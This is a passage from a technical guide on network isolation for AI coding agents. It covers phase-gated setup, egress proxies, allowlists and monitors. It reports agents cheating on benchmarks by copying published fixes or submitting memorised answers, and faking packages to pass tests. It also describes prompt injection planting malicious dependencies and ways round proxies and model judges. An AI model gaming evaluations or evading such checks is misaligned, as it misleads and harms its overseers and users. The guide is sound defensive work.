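| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | fell by less than 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

These drops mostly reflect lost access to published answers. A second agent examined the 731 Opus 4.8 runs on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, Opus had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it had searched the project's git history for the later commit that fixed the bug. Of the runs that solved their task, 63% had retrieved the fix.

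The result for Opus 4.6 also suggests that restricting network access did not seriously harm ordinary coding work. If it had, the older model should have done worse too, unless it hardly used the network. Agents could still install packages, so the comparison does not show how they perform with no network access.

The drop can't be attributed to the network alone, because Jain blocked the web and the git history together and reported no run with only one of them blocked. The git history can matter more than the network. Liu and colleagues ran 60 SWE-bench Pro trials with Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 39 with both available and 30 with both blocked. It cheated in 19 of the trials where both were available. It identified the fix from the git history in 17 and fetched source code over the network in 7, and in some it did both.

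Blocking the network does not stop a model from finding an answer that is already on disk. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, saw one model's SWE-bench Pro score jump by 20% over a weekend of training. Its *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* traces the jump to git history left in the task images. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes two separate fixes, one that hides the history and one that blocks GitHub's domains. Jain also saw more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

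Other benchmarks have the same problem. In an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing documentation, agents retrieved the original pull request in 31% of runs and copied from other agents' work on a shared machine in another 6%. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that no benchmark it surveyed enforces network-level isolation, so some published scores may partly measure an agent's ability to search.

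A company that closes the network for its private code shouldn't expect a loss of 14 or 21 points, because nobody has published the fixes for its bugs. The loss could be real if the company maintains its own copy of an open-source project, where finding the fix upstream is often the right way to do the job, even though it counts as cheating in a benchmark.

### Task success in "Permission Denied"

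Davidovich and colleagues measured what security restrictions cost when there is no answer to look up in a project's later history. They ran 12 models, each in a fixed agent program such as Codex or Claude Code, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three runs per task at each of three levels:

- **Control:** the agent is root, with an open network and a writable file system.
- **Non-root:** the agent is an ordinary user, but the network and file system stay open.
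- **Strictest:** the agent is an ordinary user with further limits on privileges, can write only to a few directories, and can contact only the domains on a fixed list of 205.

The operating system and a proxy enforced the rules, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent learned of a restriction only when a command failed.

Every model had a lower success rate and a higher cost per task at the strictest level. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the rules, so part of each drop in success was unavoidable.

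Most of the drop in success rate came from removing root access, before any network rule applied. Averaging the published results for the 12 models gives a success rate of about 74% at the control level, 61% without root, and 59% at the strictest level. The network allowlist, file restrictions and extra privilege limits together account for only the last two points. That figure probably understates the effect of the network rules on their own, because some tasks that failed without root would also have failed if a download had been blocked. A complete block would lower the success rate further, since the allowlist includes the main package registries.

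The network allowlist alone made only one task impossible, because that task required a file from Hugging Face, which is not on the list. Agents still passed it in 13 runs by submitting the expected number, which they may have memorised in training. The checker accepted the number without evidence that they had calculated it.

Restrictions rarely made agents stop early. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, early stops rose from 2.4% of runs to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Davidovich and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, with 100 runs per task at the control level and 100 at the strictest. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling a set of tools from source. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. An offline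 agent therefore needs a limit on time or spending. Telling it in advance that the network is closed might reduce this waste, but the experiment didn't test that.

The study counts blocked actions but has no separate score for compliance. Of the 2,051 runs at the strictest level with complete records, 675 had at least one blocked action and 500 had a blocked network request. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 refusals. These counts don't measure disobedience, because the agents didn't know the rules and package installers often retry failed downloads automatically. Matter's experiments come closer to measuring compliance, because the agents were given a written rule that nothing enforced. Most SetupX runs broke it.

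## Allowing the network during setup and closing it before the agent starts

A phase-gated policy gives the sandbox an internet connection while a script installs the project's dependencies, then removes the connection before the model chooses its first command. People on the project write the script in advance, so a hostile instruction in a bug report can't change what the script does, and the agent reads the report only after the connection has been removed.

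### The sequence in Codex cloud

Suppose a company asks Codex to fix a time-zone bug in a web application that uses one private npm package. OpenAI's service goes through roughly these steps:

1. It creates a container and checks out the repository.
2. It runs the setup script with full internet access. The script can read the environment's configured secrets, in this case a token for the private registry, and it installs the packages in the lockfile.
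3. It deletes the secrets.
4. It saves the state of the container as a snapshot, so that later tasks can skip the installation.
5. It applies the agent's network setting, which is "Off" unless someone has changed it.
6. It starts the agent, which edits the code and runs the tests with the packages already on disk.

OpenAI's *Cloud environments* doesn't specify whether step 3 comes before step 4. A company that builds this sequence itself should do step 3 first, or the snapshot may contain the secrets.

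Deleting a secret's variable doesn't delete copies of its value, and setup scripts can easily create copies. OpenAI runs the setup script in its own Bash session, so an `export` there doesn't reach the agent. OpenAI suggests adding variables that must persist to `~/.bashrc`. A developer whose private install keeps failing in the agent phase might put the registry token in that file, where any command the agent runs can read it. Tokens also end up in `.npmrc` files and git remote URLs.

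npm can take the token from a variable named in `.npmrc`, which keeps the value out of the file. The last line of the setup script can search the disk for the token and stop with an error if it finds one. The search will miss an encoded copy, so a token that expires within the hour is worth having as well.

### How Copilot and Claude Code differ

Codex comes closest to the textbook version of this policy. The defaults that GitHub and Anthropic document leave more open once the agent has started:

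| Service | Network during setup | Agent's network by default | Configured values the agent's commands can read | Life of the prepared sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Unrestricted | Off | Ordinary environment variables | Up to 12 hours |
| Copilot cloud agent | Not covered by the firewall | Package registries and other recommended hosts | Variables and secrets, except those for MCP servers | One session |
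| Claude Code cloud | Same level as the session | "Trusted" allowlist | Environment variables | About seven days |

A Copilot project defines its setup steps in `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, which GitHub runs before the agent starts. Copilot's firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, so setup steps can contact any address, and MCP servers can do so at any time. The agent can also download packages itself, because the recommended allowlist permits it. An organisation owner who wants something close to Codex's default can turn that list off, leave the firewall on, and stop repositories from adding their own hosts. Setup can still install packages, but the agent's shell commands can then contact only the hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub.

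Secrets need more care in Copilot. According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, the secrets an administrator configures for the agent are available as environment variables to both the setup steps and the agent. GitHub masks their values in the session logs, but commands can still use them.

Private packages hosted on GitHub can avoid this problem. The setup job can install them with its automatic token, once an administrator has given the repository access to each package. Copilot then works with a different token, which by default can't read the organisation's private packages, as GitHub explains. This has much the same effect as deleting the secret between phases. It doesn't work for a registry outside GitHub, because that registry's token has to be stored as a secret that the agent can also read.

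Claude Code's cloud environments apply one network access level to both the setup script and the session that follows, so the network can't be closed between them. The installs fail under "None", while "Trusted" leaves the agent able to reach the package registries. Anthropic reruns the setup script whenever the allowed hosts change, so switching from "Trusted" to "None" after building the snapshot would apparently make the script run again without a network and fail. For Claude to work offline, a project's dependencies have to be in the repository, as with Go's vendoring.

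OpenAI's own products also differ. Its hosted sandboxes, which developers use to run agents in their own applications, allow outbound access by default, so a company that moves a task there from Codex cloud has to restrict access explicitly.

### What a correct switch requires

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a switch in more detail than any of these vendors do. The researchers trained a language model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments, many of them coding tasks. They couldn't cut the network entirely because setup had to clone repositories and install packages, but the agents used the connection to cheat. In one set of tasks, the researchers removed later commits from the git history, but agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the finished fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

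In their system, all sandbox traffic goes through an egress proxy, which applies a separate policy to each sandbox. When setup ends, the environment's server sends a request to switch to the agent's policy. The request returns only once the new policy is in force, and the agent runs its first command after that. If the server didn't wait, the agent's first few commands might run on the open network.

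By the time the request returns, every connection opened under the old policy is closed, including tunnels still waiting for a reply. For encrypted traffic, a proxy usually checks the server's name against the policy only when a program asks for a tunnel, and then passes bytes in both directions. If the proxy only refused new tunnels after setup, a background process could keep using one it had already opened for hours, and any command the agent ran could give that process data to send. Ordinary firewalls have the same weakness if they check only new connections.

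Zarov and colleagues also keep the rules where the agent can't change them, in the proxy and in a network policy in Kubernetes, the system that manages the containers. They do this because their agents have root access inside the sandbox and could rewrite almost any file there.

Closing the network after setup is less reliable in GitLab's Duo Agent Platform because its sandbox program runs inside the job and starts after the project's `setup_script`, which runs unrestricted. GitLab has a setting that fails the job if the sandbox can't start, but the check depends on finding the sandbox program in the job. A setup script or custom image can supply its own copy of that program, so GitLab doesn't guarantee isolation in those cases.

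A service can also shut the sandbox down after setup, copy its disk, and start the agent in a new sandbox whose network was never open, instead of closing the network on a running one. No process, connection or variable survives from setup, although a malicious package can still leave files behind. Anthropic's snapshots already keep only files, for speed. However, any database or other service that setup started has to be restarted.

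Whichever method a service uses, the agent shouldn't start unless the restriction is in place. For example, with the local sandbox that GitHub (2026) added to its Copilot app in September, the app requests a policy when a session starts, and the shell fails with an error if the operating system can't enforce it.

OpenAI's documentation gives the order of Codex's steps but doesn't explain what happens to open connections. An administrator can find out by having the setup script start a program that sends a line of text every second to a server the company owns. The lines should stop arriving before the agent runs its first command.

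### When the agent needs a package that setup didn't install

To test the time-zone fix, the agent may want a library that freezes the clock. The setup script didn't install one, and the agent can't download it now. Matter's experiments, described in the previous section, suggest that the agent may well write a fake version to get the tests to pass.

The safest remedy is for the agent to request the package and stop, as in any offline sandbox, until a person has reviewed the request. The reviewer checks that the package is the intended one, since a misspelt name can belong to an attacker, and updates the lockfile in a separate job. Setup then runs again and the agent continues. A developer at a desk may wait ten minutes for this, but a task left running overnight may stall until morning.

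Projects can reduce the number of these requests by installing more in advance. OpenAI's example setup script presumably includes the optional test dependencies for this reason. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to contact it. A maintainer can review a month of these warnings to see which packages belong in the setup file. But every addition puts more third-party code in the sandbox, so installing everything anyone might want isn't a good solution.

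Other vendors let the agent fetch the package itself. Copilot allows this through the recommended allowlist and Claude Code through "Trusted", although packages Claude installs during a session don't carry over to other sessions. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* lets the agent rerun the install command when a branch changes its dependencies. These arrangements remove the wait, but they keep a route to the registries open throughout the agent phase, and a request to a registry can carry data out. An internal mirror, covered in a later section, narrows that route.

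On a developer's own computer, Codex asks for approval before it runs a command that needs the network. The developer sees a command such as `npm install` and a package name, which is enough to catch an odd request but doesn't show what the package contains. OpenAI also offers a reviewer agent that checks these requests for signs of exfiltration and refuses the action if the review itself fails. This saves the developer time but requires extra model calls, and it makes network access depend on a model's judgement again.

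Sometimes the package is missing because setup failed partway. According to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, if one setup step fails, Copilot skips the rest and starts work in the environment as it is. A Claude Code session, by contrast, fails to start if the setup script returns an error. Anthropic suggests adding `|| true` to non-critical commands so that an occasional failed install doesn't block the session, but this also hides the failure, so it shouldn't be used for anything the tests need. Copilot users can add a project instruction for the agent to begin with a short command that checks for the main packages, and to stop if the check fails.

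### When a package steals during setup

A malicious package can still steal the registry token during installation, because the network is still open. Such packages usually run through install scripts, which the section on pinning covered.

GitLab's setup script is an especially attractive place to run such a package. The Japanese edition of GitLab's guide warns that the script can read every variable in the job, including the access token of the user who started it. GitLab recommends keeping the script short.

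A stricter remedy is to download packages with the token and run their code without it. In an npm project, `npm ci --ignore-scripts` fetches and unpacks everything, including the private package. After the token is removed, `npm rebuild` runs the build scripts that the project has approved. Doing both in one shell script is less secure, because a process keeps a copy of the environment variables it started with, and another program running as the same user can often read them. A Dockerfile is safer because it can make a secret available to a single command. Separating the steps complicates setup, and some packages will fail at the second step if their build scripts need the token.

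The other remedy is to restrict the setup network to the hosts that the installation needs. This stops malware from sending stolen data to the attacker's own server. It wouldn't have stopped Shai-Hulud 2 in most projects, because that malware used GitHub, which setup usually needs. Keeping the token away from package code helps in both cases, so it should come first.

Whether a company can restrict the setup network at all depends on the service:

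- **Codex cloud:** OpenAI gives setup scripts full internet access, and the domain list in the settings applies to the agent.
- **Copilot:** the company has to run the agent on its own machines, or on GitHub's larger machines inside an Azure private network, and control the traffic there. Copilot's own firewall doesn't work on self-hosted machines, so the company also takes over the restriction on the agent phase.
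- **Claude Code:** the environment's allowlist covers setup, and also stays in force for the session.

Somebody has to maintain the list of allowed hosts. If a package's downloads move to a new host, every setup that installs the package fails until that person updates the list, and the error often looks like a fault in the package.

### When the agent changes what the next setup runs

An agent without a network can still edit files, and some of those files control what the next setup does online. Suppose a hostile comment in the bug report leads the agent to add a malicious dependency with a plausible name. Nothing leaks during the task because the agent can't download the package. The pull request contains a correct fix for the time-zone bug and a few new entries in a lockfile thousands of lines long. The next time setup runs on that branch, it installs the package with the network open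 and the registry token present, so the phase-gated policy has only delayed the leak by one task.

A service can defend against this by taking setup files only from a branch whose changes a person has reviewed. GitLab reads its configuration file only from the default branch, and Copilot's setup file has no effect until it is on the default branch. Cursor prepares its saved environments from the configuration on the default branch. Codex and Claude Code keep the setup script in the service's settings, outside the repository, where the agent can't reach it.

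This protects the script itself, but a script that runs `pnpm install` installs what the project's dependency files specify, and those files may come from another branch. Codex, for example, prepares its cached container from the default branch. When a task starts, it checks out the task's branch and runs an optional maintenance script to update dependencies that have changed. In OpenAI's list of steps, this happens before the agent's network setting takes effect. If the maintenance script installs packages, an agent's earlier edits to that branch can determine what it installs. A maintenance script that downloads nothing is safer.

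Claude Code's SessionStart hooks leave a similar gap. These commands run every time a session starts or resumes, and Anthropic recommends them for installing a project's dependencies. They come from a settings file in the cloned repository, so if that file is edited on a working branch, the edited commands run at the branch's next session with whatever network access the environment has.

Review rules have to cover the setup file, any script it calls, the list of dependencies, the lockfile, the package manager's configuration, and hooks. By default, anyone with write access to a repository can edit Copilot's setup file. GitHub and GitLab both recommend a CODEOWNERS file, which names the people who must approve changes to particular files, together with branch rules that enforce it.

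Reviewing these files takes time, and the rule prevents some useful work. An agent upgrading a library can't test the upgrade, since the new version won't be in the sandbox until someone has merged the change. GitHub partly addresses this for the setup file by running a changed version as an ordinary workflow in the pull request. That shows whether the file works, but it may run an unmerged change with network access, so the job should have as few permissions as possible. GitHub's example gives the job only read access to the repository.

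By contrast, GitHub (2026) has since July read the instructions for Copilot's code review from the pull request's own branch, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. This also lets whoever wrote the pull request write instructions for its reviewer. The same release put code review behind a firewall by default, which limits what a hostile instruction can do.

### When the snapshot goes out of date

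Saving the prepared sandbox can make tasks much faster. In the forum thread *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a developer with an Elixir application reports that full setup on Codex often takes 13 minutes or longer, and changes of a few lines take 15 minutes even with caching. This is one person's experience with an unusually heavy project, but it shows why developers would want to avoid running setup from scratch for every task.

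The simplest problem with an aging snapshot is that its packages no longer match the code. Anthropic rebuilds the snapshot when someone changes the setup script or the allowed hosts, and otherwise after about seven days. A new lockfile isn't one of those triggers, so a setup script that installs the project's dependencies can leave sessions with last week's versions. Codex's 12-hour limit keeps the mismatch smaller. Its users can also press "Reset cache", which on business plans affects everyone who shares the environment.

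A mismatch between the installed packages and the code is hard to repair once the agent is offline. If a test fails because the installed library lacks a function that the code now calls, the agent can't install the right version and may rewrite the code to suit the old one. A check at the start of each task can compare the lockfile with a copy saved during setup and stop the task if they differ.

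An old snapshot is also a security problem because it can still contain a malicious release that the registry has since removed. If the snapshot is shared, every colleague who uses it gets that release. Copies of tokens that setup left on disk also remain for as long as the snapshot is kept. Cursor warns that `.env.local` files present when someone takes a snapshot can become part of it.

Scheduled rebuilds deal with most of this. Rebuilding nightly and after every merged change to the lockfile keeps the installed packages close to what the code requires and limits how long a bad package stays installed. But each rebuild runs setup again, with the network open and the secrets present. Without a lockfile, frequent rebuilds also increase the chance of picking up a malicious release in its first few hours.

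Someone also has to watch for failed rebuilds. When a rebuild fails in Cursor, agents continue to start from the last working snapshot. This lets people keep working, but a broken install script can go unnoticed for weeks while the environment gets older. An alert when the active snapshot is more than a few days old would catch the problem.

Copilot avoids the problem by running its setup steps in a fresh environment at the start of every session. The developer has to wait for the setup job, which can run for at most 59 minutes. Caching package downloads can shorten the wait, but it raises some of the same questions about what the cache contains.

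### Whether tests need a phase of their own

Some tests need the network after setup has ended, such as the end-to-end tests in the earlier example, which call the Alpaca trading service. Some of Zarov and colleagues' environments also need wider access while grading an agent's work. Their proxy can change a sandbox's policy at any time, so grading can have its own rules.

Copying this by reopening the agent's sandbox to the network whenever tests run is risky, because the tests execute code that the agent has just written. If a hostile instruction leads the agent to put a command in a test file, a command that would have failed in the offline agent phase will run with a connection in the test phase. An agent that can start a test run at any time effectively has network access all the time. Replies from live services are another source of untrusted text.

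Zarov and colleagues rejected a related design, in which the trusted server would build and grade the agents' programs, for a similar reason. It would have made tampering in the sandbox irrelevant, but it would also have run code controlled by the agents, with network access, next to the reference answers. In a company, that code would run next to production credentials.

A separate sandbox is safer. Once the agent has finished and a person has reviewed the change, the test pipeline checks out the commit in a fresh environment that can contact only the trading service. This environment holds a key for a test account with no real money, but no registry token or SSH key. Many companies can use their existing pipeline for this. On GitHub, Copilot's sessions and setup steps can't read the secrets of ordinary workflows, so the key can be stored with those secrets. The reviewer should still read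 changes to test files carefully, because the code in those files will have access to the key when the pipeline runs.

The agent then learns about a live failure only after a review and a pipeline run, which slows debugging. That is acceptable for most projects, because recorded replies cover the everyday cases and only a few tests need the real service. It works poorly for a team building the connection to the trading service itself, because nearly every useful test needs the live service. That team would do better to give the agent access to the service's test server for the whole task, with credentials that work nowhere else.

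## Allowing only listed domains and request types

An allowlist keeps part of the network open throughout the agent phase, so the agent can install a package that the setup script missed. All outgoing requests pass through an egress proxy, a server that refuses any request to a domain that isn't on the list. How much protection this gives depends on how much of each request the proxy can read.

### What the proxy can read

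Nearly all package downloads use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic with a protocol called TLS. When an agent runs `pip install`, a proxy that doesn't decrypt anything works roughly like this:

1. pip asks the proxy for a connection to `pypi.org` on port 443.
2. The proxy looks for `pypi.org` on its list. If the name isn't there, the proxy returns an error and the install fails.
3. If the name is there, the proxy looks up its numeric address and connects.
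4. pip sets up encryption with PyPI's server. Its opening message normally includes the server's name in readable form.
5. The proxy passes encrypted bytes in both directions until one side closes the connection.

The proxy can record the host name, port, time and number of bytes, but the path, method (whether the request reads or writes), headers and body are encrypted. A monitor that only watches the operating system gets even less information. As Joos and Pradel (2026) explain in *AgentBouncer*, installing a package and sending data to an attacker both look to such a monitor like a connection to some numeric address on port 443.

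The program making the request supplies the host name and may supply a false one. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the guide to Claude Code's local sandbox, warns that code inside may be able to reach unlisted hosts through domain fronting, which takes advantage of many websites sharing the same servers. A proxy can make some checks without decrypting traffic. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for grading coding agents. Its proxy refuses a connection if the name in step 4 points to a different host from the one in step 1, or if an allowed name leads to an internal address. These checks can't detect a different name inside the encrypted part, so Anthropic recommends a decrypting proxy to anyone who needs a stronger guarantee.

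All of this assumes that the sandbox has no way around the proxy, which the section on leaving enforcement to the container covers.

### What decryption costs

To read a whole request, the proxy has to impersonate the destination. It makes a certificate for `pypi.org`, signs it with a certificate authority the company controls, and presents it to pip. pip then encrypts its request for the proxy, which decrypts it, checks it, and re-encrypts it for the real server. This works only if the software in the sandbox trusts that certificate authority.

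Establishing that trust can take more than copying one file, because Java, Node.js and many Python programs keep their own lists of trusted authorities and each may need a separate setting. A tool that accepts only its maker's certificate won't work at all. Certificates aside, some tools work poorly with proxies. Anthropic says Bun, a JavaScript tool, has trouble fetching packages through the proxy in its cloud service. An agent might also respond to a certificate error by turning off certificate checks in a project file, and that change could reach production with the pull request.

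The authority's private key needs protection too, because anyone who obtains it can impersonate any website to a machine that trusts the authority. A company should create an authority used only for its sandboxes and keep it off developers' laptops.

All traffic through the proxy is also readable there, including registry tokens, private code and, if the connection to the model takes the same route, the agent's prompts. Careless logging would therefore expose the data the proxy is meant to protect. For most investigations, it is enough to log the host, method and path, without the body or query parameters.

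Decryption doesn't cover all traffic either. Joos and Pradel's proxy can read HTTPS requests, but for other kinds of connection it gets only the host and port. A policy that depends on reading requests has to block those connections, including git over SSH, or allow them based on the host name alone.

A company can limit these drawbacks by decrypting only the traffic to hosts that accept uploads, such as its code host, and checking the rest by hostname.

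### The preset lists

Few people want to work out which hosts a build needs, so vendors supply lists of allowed domains. Davidovich and colleagues adapted Anthropic's list for the experiments described earlier.

| Preset | Size | Examples beyond package registries and code hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, "Common dependencies" | 71 domains (May 2026) | `google.com`, `microsoft.com`, `oracle.com` |
| Copilot, recommended allowlist | Five categories of host (August 2026) | Certificate authorities, browser downloads for Playwright |
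| Claude Code cloud, "Trusted" | About 200 entries (July 2026) | Amazon and Google cloud services, monitoring services such as Datadog |
| *Permission Denied* | 205 entries | Nearly identical to "Trusted", plus OpenRouter, which served the models |

A list's size is a poor measure of how much it allows. OpenAI lists `pythonhosted.org` but not `files.pythonhosted.org`, the host from which pip downloads packages, so its entries presumably cover subdomains. If so, its `google.com` entry allows many services unrelated to building software. Anthropic's entries match one exact host unless they start with `*.`, and GitHub alone accounts for twelve of them. But one of its 14 wildcards, `*.amazonaws.com`, covers servers and storage that any Amazon customer, including an attacker, can rent.

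The setting names can also be misleading. "None" blocks the session's network in Claude Code, but in Codex it is an empty allowlist for the user to fill in, and "Off" blocks everything.

No preset list fits every project. Neither OpenAI's list nor Anthropic's includes Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models, or CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistics language R. Davidovich and colleagues found that the reference solutions to their benchmark tasks used 30 domains, only nine of which were on their list. They deliberately didn't add the other 21, but only the Hugging Face task mentioned earlier became impossible solely because a domain was missing.

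The rest remained possible because the same software was usually available from an allowed host. On one task that needed an R package, CRAN's main mirrors returned an error in 31 of 36 runs. The agents kept trying other mirrors until they found the package in an allowed operating-system repository. A missing domain therefore tends to delay a task more than it prevents the agent from finishing, at least with a list this broad, since a shorter list would offer fewer substitutes.

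A project with pinned dependencies can still use a very short list. A typical Python project needs `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, and most of the other entries in "Trusted" would only add risk. A maintainer can build the list by starting from Codex's "None", or from Claude Code's "Custom" level without the default domains, then running the build and reviewing each host that the proxy refuses. For Copilot, the maintainer can find the refused hosts in GitHub's pull-request warnings.

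Short allowlists tend to grow. When a command in Claude Code's local sandbox tries to reach a new host, the developer can refuse, allow it once, or allow it permanently. A developer who has seen the same prompt five times will probably allow the host permanently. An administrator can turn on `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which blocks unlisted hosts without prompting the developer. `deniedDomains` blocks particular hosts even when a wildcard would allow them. In Anthropic's cloud service, administrators can't impose one list on every member's environments, so somebody has to check each environment individually.

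### Domain rules and URL rules

GitHub lets administrators add two kinds of rule to Copilot's firewall, and its documentation illustrates them with a fictional company's package server:

- **Domain rule:** `packages.contoso.corp` allows that host and its subdomains, such as `prod.packages.contoso.corp`. It doesn't allow `artifacts.contoso.corp`, which is a separate host in the same company.
- **URL rule:** `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` allows only addresses that begin that way, such as `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/tags/latest`. It refuses `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-2`, and it refuses the same host over FTP, an older file-transfer protocol.

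Suppose the server holds packages for every team in the company. The domain rule lets an agent working on project 1 also request project 2's packages, and only the server's own login can block those requests. The URL rule limits the agent to its own project. Neither rule specifies a request method, so an upload to an allowed path would presumably get through.

The same line can mean different things in different products. In Copilot, `packages.contoso.corp` also matches its subdomains. In Claude Code's cloud settings, it matches only that exact host, and the subdomains need a second line starting with `*.`. A team that copies its list from Claude Code to Copilot therefore allows more hosts than it intended, and copying from Copilot to Claude Code may break builds that need the subdomains.

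Zarov and colleagues needed path rules for a different reason. Their agents downloaded finished solutions from the same code host that setup needed, and a domain rule couldn't block one use without blocking the other. In one group of tasks, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from network downloads. Their proxy applies an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method, so it can block one repository and allow others on the same host.

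Path rules work best when addresses follow a predictable pattern. A company can limit an agent to its own repositories on GitHub because the organisation's name comes first in the path. But GitHub redirects release downloads to a separate file host with long generated addresses, so it is hard to write a narrow rule for that host. Path rules are also hard to maintain for registries, because a rule that lists every package in a large lockfile needs hundreds of entries and changes with each update.

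### What an allowed domain lets through

The main weakness of a domain allowlist is that it admits a whole service when the build needs only part of it. Registries let people publish packages as well as download them, and code hosts accept commits, comments and files. Anthropic warns in its guide to the local sandbox that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can create a path for exfiltration.

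Houlamy and colleagues make the same point about their own proxy, which controls where a connection goes but not what it carries. They describe a gap between the rule and its purpose. A task needs particular operations, such as downloading a library, but the proxy can only allow or refuse destinations. An agent could use a permitted service to look up a published answer, or attack the service itself. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, the agents attacked a package mirror they were permitted to contact, as the next section explains. Checking individual requests would narrow the gap, but only if the proxy decrypts them.

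Removing the project's own credentials gives only limited protection. It stops the agent from publishing under the company's name, but anyone can open an account on a public service, so the attacker may already have one.

A site that only serves files to the public is fairly safe to allow, because an attacker gains nothing from data that ends up in the site operator's private logs. Services where strangers can store data or run servers are riskier. They include most code hosts and every large cloud platform. Monitoring services are a poor fit for an agent's list because they exist to receive data from programs. An administrator who starts from a preset can remove monitoring services first, since most builds don't need them. Code hosts are harder to drop because many projects download something from GitHub.

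### Limiting requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS

Every web request has a method that indicates its purpose. GET retrieves a file or page, HEAD retrieves only information about it, and OPTIONS checks what the server supports. POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE create, change or remove something. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.

This blocks the ordinary ways of uploading to an allowed service, including publishing a package, posting a comment and storing a file. It would also have stopped the script in OpenAI's GitHub issue example, even if the destination had been on the list, because the script uses POST.

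Most package downloads still work because they use GET, but some harmless operations fail because they use POST. Git uses POST to fetch as well as push over HTTPS, so `git clone` fails unless the service handles git separately. Some web APIs also use POST for searches, and npm uploads its audit report.

Read requests can still carry data out, but the harm depends on the destination. If a malicious package puts a key in a request to PyPI, the key reaches PyPI's operators, and the attacker probably never sees it. But if the list includes a wildcard for a cloud platform's domains, the package can send the key to a server that the attacker rents there. Limiting request methods is therefore much more useful with a short list than with a broad preset. With full access, it does little beyond stopping simple uploads.

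The limit also relies on servers following the convention, and some older or badly designed services make changes in response to a GET request. Because the method is part of the encrypted request, a proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to enforce the limit. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives an example for the company's sandboxes in which a few lines of code refuse every request except GET and log each refusal.

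### Limits on the amount of data

A proxy can count bytes without decrypting traffic, so a limit on outgoing data is easy to add. The limit protects large amounts of data far better than small amounts.

An install that makes 600 requests of about 1 kB each sends 0.6 MB, so a limit of 5 MB of outgoing data per task leaves plenty of room for normal work. A 50 MB repository would exceed that limit even if compressed to a quarter of its size. A 40-byte access key would fit easily, and adding it to a request changes the size less than an ordinary difference in headers does.

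Lowering the limit doesn't solve this, because any limit that allows a package request also lets 40 bytes of data out. Files of intermediate size are also a problem, since a company's pricing formula might take up 20 kB and be worth more than the rest of the repository.

The connection to the model should be handled separately, because the agent program sends source code over it all day and would quickly reach the limit on outbound data. The total should also carry over from one task to the next, or an attacker could take the repository in pieces.

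A decrypting proxy can search outgoing requests for the exact value of a known key. This catches accidents, such as an agent posting a log that contains the key, but it misses encoded copies. Keeping the key out of the sandbox is more reliable.

### Judging each request with a model

Fixed rules can't determine whether a particular upload makes sense for the task. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer uses a second language model to decide. AgentBouncer intercepts file operations, program launches and network requests before they take effect. For an HTTPS request, a decrypting proxy supplies the method, full URL and body.

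Asking a model about every operation would be too slow, so AgentBouncer first checks its earlier decisions and a set of 60 general rules that allow routine operations. If none applies, the second model receives the operation along with the user's task, the current command and the agent's explanation for it. The model checks whether the operation is necessary and safe. An unsafe operation fails with a permission error, and the agent can continue its other work. On a typical task, AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions and used the model for fewer than eight.

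Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks planted in ordinary bug-fixing tasks. Some sent data out, while others damaged files or processes. AgentBouncer cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% to 10.59%. On tasks with no attack, the agent solved 72.94% with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, so the checks didn't noticeably hurt its work. They added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task.

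One test attack read a system configuration file and sent it to a server whose name suggested routine telemetry. AgentBouncer usually allowed the read, which is harmless on its own, and blocked the upload every time. AgentSentinel, a comparable defence, has no access to request addresses or bodies. In 100 network attacks, it classified the connection to the attacker as safe 32 times, compared with two for AgentBouncer. The systems differ in other ways, so AgentBouncer's decryption may not explain the whole gap.

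These results may not apply to leaks through familiar services. The attacks in the test used servers that the researchers controlled, and a POST to an unknown telemetry host looks more suspicious than a comment on GitHub. The model can also approve a whole group of addresses for reading, and later reads in that group are then not checked. Prompt injection can influence the second model too, because it reads the task description. Attacks that put text there succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice as often as the others. A company could still use a model like this behind an allowlist, where it would only judge requests to hosts that someone has already approved.

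### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A proxy that can modify requests can add a credential to each one as it leaves the sandbox. The agent's command contacts a private service without a token, the proxy adds the token, and the service responds as usual. Because the token is never in the sandbox, an injected instruction or malicious package can't read it from there.

Cloudflare, which sells a proxy that adds credentials to requests, describes an ordinary token in an environment variable as the simplest option and the least secure. It says a short-lived token tied to the sandbox's identity is safer, but many services don't accept one. Cloudflare's proxy can add a different credential for each host and for each sandbox, so two agents can use the same service with different permissions.

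A proxy that hides credentials from the agent also has to check what each request does. If it adds a powerful token to every request for a host, an injected instruction can make the agent delete a repository, even though the agent never sees the token.

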